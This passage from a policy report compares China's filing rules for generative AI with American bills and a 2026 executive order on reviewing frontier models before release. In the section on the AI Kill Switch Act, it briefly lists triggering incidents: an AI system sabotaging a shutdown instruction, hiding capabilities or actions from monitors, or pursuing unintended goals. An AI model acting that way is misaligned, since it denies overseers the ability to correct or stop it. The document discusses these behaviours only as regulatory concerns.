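This fits the purpose of the system. In their analysis of the Measures, the academics Zou and Zhang describe the main concern as the safety and security of information content. But this focus means that a model with the hacking ability reported for Anthropic's Mythos might pass every test in the standard, while a far weaker chatbot that answered every question on subversion and separatism would fail. Even at the minimum of 20 questions each, those two subjects make up 8 per cent of the refusal bank, and a model may answer no more than 5 per cent of the questions in it.

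### What the government softened in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the Measures in April 2023. Han Kun (2023) notes that seven government bodies issued the final version only three months later, on 10 July. The table compares DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the draft with the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Research and development within scope | Exempt if the public gets no service |
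| Who must be assessed and file | Anyone serving the public | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Timing | Before the service starts | No timing stated |
| Output | "Shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its accuracy | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Users' real identity | Required | No such clause |
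| Bad output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct it promptly and report it |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though other laws still apply |

Some of these changes made the rule possible to follow, since no developer could promise that a language model's output would be true. India's clause on "unreliable" models had much the same problem a year later.

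The more important exemption is for research and internal use. The Chinese wording of the draft left unclear whether the rules covered all research or only research aimed at public services, but the final text clearly exempts both research and internal use. A company can train a model of any size and use it for its own work without filing anything. This boundary is sensible for a regulator worried about what the public reads, but the filing system starts too late to guard against theft of the weights or a dangerous model operating inside the company.

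The final version still makes upholding core socialist values the first duty, and it still holds providers responsible as producers of the content. It also added an article on services from abroad. If one breaks the rules, the CAC can tell other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which can mean blocking it.

### What the records show

The CAC publishes new filings about every two months. The totals below come from its notices, some through MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its follow-up for March and April, TMTPost (2026) and Yicai (2026). The April row and the February registrations were calculated by addition.

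| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 48 filings in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October. Registrations grew faster, from 46 to 224 over the same two periods. The authorities have also applied the procedure to new kinds of product. Yicai counted seven services that run on mobile phones among the July and August filings, and the CAC's latest notice lists three more, along with a service that imitates human companionship or conversation.

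These totals count only successful applications. The notices do not include the number of applicants who were turned down, gave up or are still waiting, so nobody can work out a refusal rate from them.

Qian examined records up to November 2025, combining generative AI filings and registrations with the much more numerous algorithm filings for deep synthesis. Private companies dominate both building models and using them in products. State-owned firms have a smaller role, with five models from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Five provincial-level areas (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80 per cent of the activity.

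Local governments pay for filings, which explains part of that concentration. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Qian warns against using the counts to measure innovation for this reason. The regulator may also be less strict than it appears, because local governments that pay companies to complete filings, and cite the number as proof of success, have little reason to want their cyberspace offices to be slow or difficult.

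For frontier models, the most important finding is that the records follow model families, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, "DeepSeek", although R1's release in January 2025 set off a rush of new products across the country. Both technical documents call for a new safety assessment after an important update, but the company organises it in-house. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to the filed details of only one of the more than 1,100 services then listed. Very likely, more than one had changed in ways that mattered.

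### Enforcement

In the earliest large case, a private company removed the apps. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT. According to Han Kun, it told the developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. App stores are a convenient place to control apps because there are few stores, and an operator that wants to stay in China has good reason to remove a doubtful app without waiting for an order.

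The authorities have since acted on a larger scale. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reports that in the first phase of a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI applications, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. At the end of June 2026, the lists of filed services and registered applications had 1,586 entries in total. Many of the 14,000 products may have broken content rules rather than filing rules, so this isn't a count of unfiled services, but it suggests that the market is several times larger than the official lists.

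Where no other law sets a penalty, the Measures provide for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the authorities order it to suspend the service, which is the penalty that matters most to a chatbot company. The maximum fine for breaking the algorithm filing rules is 100,000 yuan. Xuhui District will pay 50 times as much for a successful model filing.

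### A formality or a veto

Filing has arguably become a formality. Companies assess themselves using their own questions, can file with some requirements unmet, and receive subsidies when they succeed. More than a thousand services have filed successfully. The algorithm rules that Article 17 relies on let officials refuse a filing only if the papers are incomplete. In the autumn of 2026, there were more than two new service filings per working day on average, on top of registrations, so officials may not read each file closely.

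Apple, one of the world's richest companies, by contrast did not launch its AI features in China first and file afterwards. Apple Intelligence reached American users in October 2024, but *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Chinese approval came only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as local partners. Tim Cook was still presenting the approval as news in Shanghai that October, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Some of the delay may have come from Apple's search for partners or from trade politics. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* warns foreign firms that filing can determine which model they use, where they host it and when they launch, and that firms that leave filing to the end may find that their foreign model can't go through the process.

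The filing requirement works as a veto on new entrants, but more like a formality for companies that already have a filing number. A company without a number can't safely offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. It has no fixed date by which it will get one, and the Measures include no appeal procedure if it doesn't. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba has its number, it can release a much stronger model under the same name with little sign of outside review. The control is therefore strictest on newcomers and foreign companies and loosest on the established developers whose next model is most likely to have a dangerous new capability. This is tolerable for supervising political speech, where the company's reliability matters more than the version of its model, but it would be a poor way to catch a frontier model with new capabilities.

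### Plans for a statute

All of this still rests on departmental rules with "interim" in their title. Han Kun considered the framework largely complete by April 2026, after four years of separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and, most recently, AI that imitates human interaction. The rules on imitating human interaction came into force in July. Merits & Tree report that in the same month China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a national AI law, and a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo called for better AI governance. Meanwhile, Hangzhou and Xiamen were consulting on local regulations to promote the AI industry.

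A national law could clarify Article 17, especially whether a provider must wait for its filing number before release and how long officials may take to issue it. The law could also require tests for dangerous capabilities or cover models that companies use only internally. Either change would affect the system far more than an increase in the number of filings.

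## American bills that would license or test models before release

No American statute requires a government body to approve an AI model before release. Legislators have proposed such a requirement, or something close to it, since 2023. A bill can bar a company from releasing a model until it has filed a form, published a report or handed the model over for testing, but this is a permission requirement only if an official can then refuse the release.

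### The licensing proposals of 2023

AI companies were among the first to ask for licences. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license work on models above some level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft published a similar plan the same month. IBM's witness at the hearing wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

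The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a framework that September. It covered sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

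The framework was about a page long and had no numerical threshold, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. It was unclear whether the licence would belong to the company or to each model. If it belonged to the company, a licensed company might be free to release its next model without asking permission, much as DeepSeek can under its existing filing in China.

The senators never turned the framework into a licensing bill, and the industry's enthusiasm faded. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

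### California and New York drop their release bans

California's S.B. 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closest to restricting releases by statute. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

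The developer would have made that judgement, not the state. An early draft would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and required developers to certify their models' safety to it under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed both the division and the perjury clause. Under the final version, the Attorney General could have sued a developer that judged wrongly. A developer would not have needed to wait for the state's approval, though its lawyers might still have made it delay a release.

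Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting. That can't be the whole explanation, because a year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has different requirements for developers above it.

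California's S.B. 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company could publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day without breaking the law, if its own framework allowed it.

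New York also removed a restriction on releasing models from its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text closely follows California's S.B. 53 and omits the ban. It keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than S.B. 53, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The largest fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

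### S. 2938: compulsory tests with no pass mark

Two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

The Department of Energy would have 90 days to create a programme offering "standardized and classified testing", in which expert teams would try to break a model's safeguards. Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and training details. Section 4 would bar anyone from deploying a covered system "unless that person is in compliance" with those two duties. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

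Section 4 requires developers to submit their models for testing, but not to obtain a licence. After the tests, the department gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, and it doesn't let any official refuse a release because of the results. A developer that takes part in the testing could therefore release its model even if the model does badly on every test. Section 5 supports this reading, since it would have little purpose in covering licensing if the bill already created it. It requires the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that includes "licensing requirements".

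The department might still gain much of a licensor's power, because the bill doesn't define "participate", set a deadline for finishing the tests or provide an appeal. Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary developer planning to launch its model Heron on 1 October, hands over the weights on 1 August. If the testers are still working on 1 October, Larkfield can argue that it is participating and is therefore allowed to launch. Officials can reply that participation lasts until the tests end, or ask for more training data. With penalties of $1 million a day or more, few companies would risk launching based on their own interpretation of the bill.

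A few other features look like drafting problems:

- Section 4 has no starting date of its own. Read literally, it would apply at once, while the department still had 90 days to create the programme in which developers must participate. India's advisory had a similar gap.
- The department would test for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". Nobody can measure this by examining a model before release.
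- A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Every chatbot does so occasionally.
- The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the bill has no matching end date for the duty to participate. A court would presumably treat the duty as lapsing too.

The definition of deployment covers only access outside the developer's custody, including the release of open weights, so a company could use a model internally without breaching the ban. But the duty to participate applies to anyone who starts a training run above the threshold, so officials could ask to examine a model that the company never meant to sell. China's filing system does not let Chinese officials do this.

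The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal for compulsory testing, to be done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The institute rightly argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. CAISI would lose influence if it tested slowly, whereas a slow tester might gain influence under S. 2938, which also doesn't include a veto.

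### The FRONTIER Act: a power to stop a model

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its contents come from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The duties accumulate with the size of the developer:

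| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

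Under the registration clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This sounds like a permission rule, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, with nothing about the model, and the official in charge cannot reject it on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

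The report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment and must include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Larkfield could publish it the moment Heron went live.

The bill would also require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce after showing that it is independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including the risk from models used only inside the company. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is difficult to calculate, and the bill leaves the method largely to verifiers and later regulations.

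The verifier sends its report to the company and Commerce at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to say whether the plan is good enough. None of this has to happen before a launch. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time, but otherwise a model might be in public use for months before it appears in a verifier's report.

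The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act, in section 8, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could use it to stop a launch or a training run. It is not a permission requirement, because a model can go ahead unless the Secretary acts.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Larkfield on 1 October, the day of Heron's launch. The Secretary can issue the order on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it.

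1. Larkfield must suspend Heron at once. It has until 11 October to ask for an expedited hearing, in which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
2. If Larkfield applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 November.
3. The provisional order expires on 15 November, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order supported by written findings.
4. A final order issued on 15 November would last until 13 February. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with new findings.

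Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Larkfield could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, a court could review the provisional order only if Larkfield claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. So a model could be off the market for 45 days without ordinary judicial review, two and a half times as long as the export licence requirement on Anthropic's models lasted in June 2026. Unlike that requirement, the order would come with a hearing, a deadline and a duty to notify Congress within three days.

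The drafters seem to have had such episodes in mind. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an attempt to use another law. But if an administration cited only the need to keep technology from foreign rivals, it could argue that the clause didn't apply.

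The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. This includes any requirement for certification or "other approval" as a condition of release. California, for example, could not revive S.B. 1047's audits. Whether S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act would survive depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill doesn't define. The clause also bars states from enforcing such obligations, so a court might well conclude that existing laws are blocked too.

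Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would not require a government test, but it would give the government much more power to act on a bad result. However, officials may not get the result in time. A company that has trained a very capable model but earns less than $5 billion would have no licensed verifier, and Commerce might first learn of the danger from the report published on launch day.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown after an incident

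On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down entirely.

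No test or filing comes before release. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill is narrower than that. A frightening capability is not enough. One of these things must have happened outside structured testing:

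- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from those monitoring it;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two could cover small events, such as an AI agent concealing a shortcut it took in a programming task. But the Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a minor incident should not lead to a shutdown.

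An operator would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would be denied, whereas under the 1938 drug law an application was approved if the government did not act in time. An operator could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. An operator that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

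The revenue test would let a new company release a very powerful model as its first product and face no duties for a year or more, because it earned nothing from the technology the year before. The definition also covers only companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only published its weights might fall outside it. Homeland Security could change the definitions by regulation, and the bill expressly calls for it to consider how companies make weights available.

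### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been asking for stronger federal rules for months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that legislation moves very slowly while AI moves at "lightning pace". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to make testing compulsory, going beyond President Trump's order on voluntary review.

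*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a statute: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits", and control over the pace of the whole industry. It still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The testing principle is the closest of Amodei's five to a permission rule. As Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models for dangers in areas including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a commercial release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He leaves open whether a developer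 would need approval before releasing a model or could release it unless the government objected, which a statute would have to specify.

The speed limit would delay a company's use of a new model in AI development, not the model's release. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human involvement. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. If Larkfield finished training Heron on 1 September and the wait started then, its researchers could not use Heron to develop a successor until some time between 31 October and 30 November. Customers could still have Heron on 1 October if it passed the tests. The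 proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14-day wait of this kind that Anthropic already imposes on itself.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its leading firms bend regulation to their own advantage. In October he had objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

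In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He argues for a statute on the grounds that voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. He also points to sacrifices Anthropic has made voluntarily, such as postponing the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

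These costs are some evidence that Amodei means what he writes, but they don't rebut Sacks's argument. A rich company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its smaller rivals more. A high enough threshold would address this concern. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer, a start-up would need $5 billion in revenue before the most expensive duties applied to it, so those duties seem unlikely to protect Anthropic from start-ups. Sacks would have a much better case if the threshold were 10^25 operations with no revenue test.

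The waiting period is a less convincing example of capture. It would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which gains the most from using its model for research. But it would also slow the companies behind it, so it could help keep the leading companies in their current order.

Reports differ on how much support Amodei has. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published a day later, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all pleading for strict limits. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. That differs greatly from Altman's position in May 2025. Agreement among competitors makes it less likely that the plan is a scheme to benefit Anthropic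 alone, but it could still be a scheme to benefit the largest companies together.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and S. 2938, which the Senate referred to its Commerce Committee in September 2025, will have to be reintroduced unless they pass in the remaining weeks, which is unlikely. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

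All three bills have sponsors from both parties, so someone in the new majority can reintroduce them. They will compete with the MONITOR Act, one of the three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared, which goes further than any of these bills by requiring approval before release. Stanton reports that a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised that AI would be a top priority.

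President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of their inaction and may cooperate. If Cohen is right, the bills will be useful over the next two years mainly as drafts for a later president. A narrower bill might do better, especially if it offered companies relief from state laws, as the FRONTIER Act does.

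California's S.B. 53 is in force, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For now, these disclosure laws are the only measures below that have been enacted, though Congress could override both.

| Proposal | Models covered | Evidence | Who decides on release | If the answer is no | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose and high-risk models | Testing and risk programmes | Independent licensing body | No licence | Never became a licensing bill |
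| S.B. 1047, California | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developer's own assessment, later audits | Developer | Release unlawful if the risk is unreasonable; state can sue | Vetoed in 2024 |
| S.B. 53, California | Over 10^26 operations | Published report and framework | Developer | No state veto | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Published framework, incident reports | Developer | No state veto | Takes effect January 2027 |
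| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 operations | Government tests; code, data and weights on request | Developer, once it has participated | Bad results don't block release; non-participation does | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties by size | Published report; licensed verifier for the largest | Developer, unless Commerce intervenes | Emergency suspension, with hearing and court review | Not passed |
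| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth over $100 million, operator's revenue at least $500 million | None before release | Developer | Shutdown order after an incident | Not passed |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier models, no threshold stated | Compulsory outside tests | Government may block | No release, training or internal use | Outline only |

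## The American review order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. It added to the testing that CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already did under voluntary agreements with developers. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and it can't give them powers over companies that Congress has not granted. Most of the order concerns the government's own computer security, and the review of new models takes up about a page in section 3.

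### Mythos and the change of policy

On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers for safety evaluations. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. By early May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models.

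The main cause of the order was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human steering. An attacker who finds such a flaw first can use it before anyone has written a fix. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations to check their own software. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the slow part of the work had become checking and fixing them. Section 3 follows the same reasoning, that defenders who get a model before everyone else have time to make repairs.

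Accounts of the order consistently name Mythos as the trigger. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said officials also feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November elections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by early May, so the White House could not treat the danger as limited to one company.

The government was not well prepared. It had cut the workforce of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, by about a third. It was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose".

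### Whether the May draft was mandatory

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The draft that reached him, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, calls for a "voluntary framework" and denies any authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* wrongly describes it as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* wrongly describes it as requiring companies to provide access.

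The mistake is understandable because officials had considered compulsory review. In early May the options included a formal government review, although some officials wanted only early access to models, with no power to block them. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported Kevin Hassett's 6 May comparison with FDA drug approval, which could have led listeners to expect a permission rule.

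Two days later, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the order would not require government approval, which left open a duty to hand models over. Mitchell's sources said that officials had considered this, and that some had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, but that by 20 May the draft was voluntary.

The signed order differs little from the May text. It shortens the access period from 90 days to 30 and gives the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a formal consulting role. The wording that denies licensing power is unchanged.

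This makes it harder to judge how much David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", won in the final negotiations. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause on licensing. All of these except the shorter period were already in the May draft. Sacks may have obtained them earlier, or prevented others from removing them at the end.

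In May, Trump dropped a voluntary scheme because of what it might become, whereas India withdrew a permission rule.

### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

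Several news organisations reported that Sacks called Trump to object. *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard, says the call came on Thursday morning and surprised White House staff, who had thought Sacks supported the order. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called to persuade Trump not to sign. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to the President only afterwards. The evidence that Sacks lobbied against the order is much stronger than the evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg did.

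Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. That might explain the postponement, but not why the White House then cut the access period by two thirds.

OpenAI reportedly supported the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The main commercial complaint was about the 90-day period, and AFP cites reports that technology companies wanted 14 days instead. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that 90 days was a real disadvantage for a company that took part, since it would release its model later than one that didn't, but they thought the security benefit was worth the delay.

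Sacks also objected that officials might later make a voluntary review compulsory. This was a reasonable fear despite the disclaimer in the draft, because a later order could drop the disclaimer. He further objected that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. This was true in May, but it depended on every developer continuing to be careful. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

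Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right urged Trump to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly also wanted Trump to sign the order.

According to WIRED, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order. Executives at several of the largest AI firms also told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever. After a meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined by telephone, Trump decided that the industry would accept 30 days. He signed the order the next day, without a ceremony.

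### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary framework for sharing models, in consultation with other officials.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting others. Read strictly, this phrase means the director sets the threshold. The director probably also decides whether a particular model has crossed it, but section 3 does not state this clearly.

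The order covers only cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at designing dangerous biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Developers also can't work out in advance whether the order covers their model, which they could do if it used a compute threshold. They have to ask officials, who share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The voluntary framework lets a developer do three things:

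1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, security and intellectual property requirements apply to this access.
3. It can work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, with the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

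Choosing partners jointly gives officials some influence over a decision that Anthropic made alone when it announced Mythos. The text does not cover disagreements between the two sides. Because the framework is voluntary, the imaginary Larkfield could presumably give Heron to a foreign bank even if officials objected. Frazier and Rozenshtein worry about the companies that are not chosen. They could be less prepared for a new kind of attack than competitors that had early access, and a secret benchmark would make it hard for outsiders to see whether the choice was fair.

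Section 3 sets no threshold for passing the tests and no procedure for handling a bad result. If the officials who test Heron found that it could break into hospital networks, they would have no instructions in the section for what to do next. Mitchell's sources had correctly predicted that the order would postpone this question.

Clause (c) states that "this section" does not authorise compulsory licensing for the development or release of AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 5 also states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company could not sue solely because the government breached clause (c).

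The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies practical weaknesses in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources the benchmark will have.

### When the 30 days end

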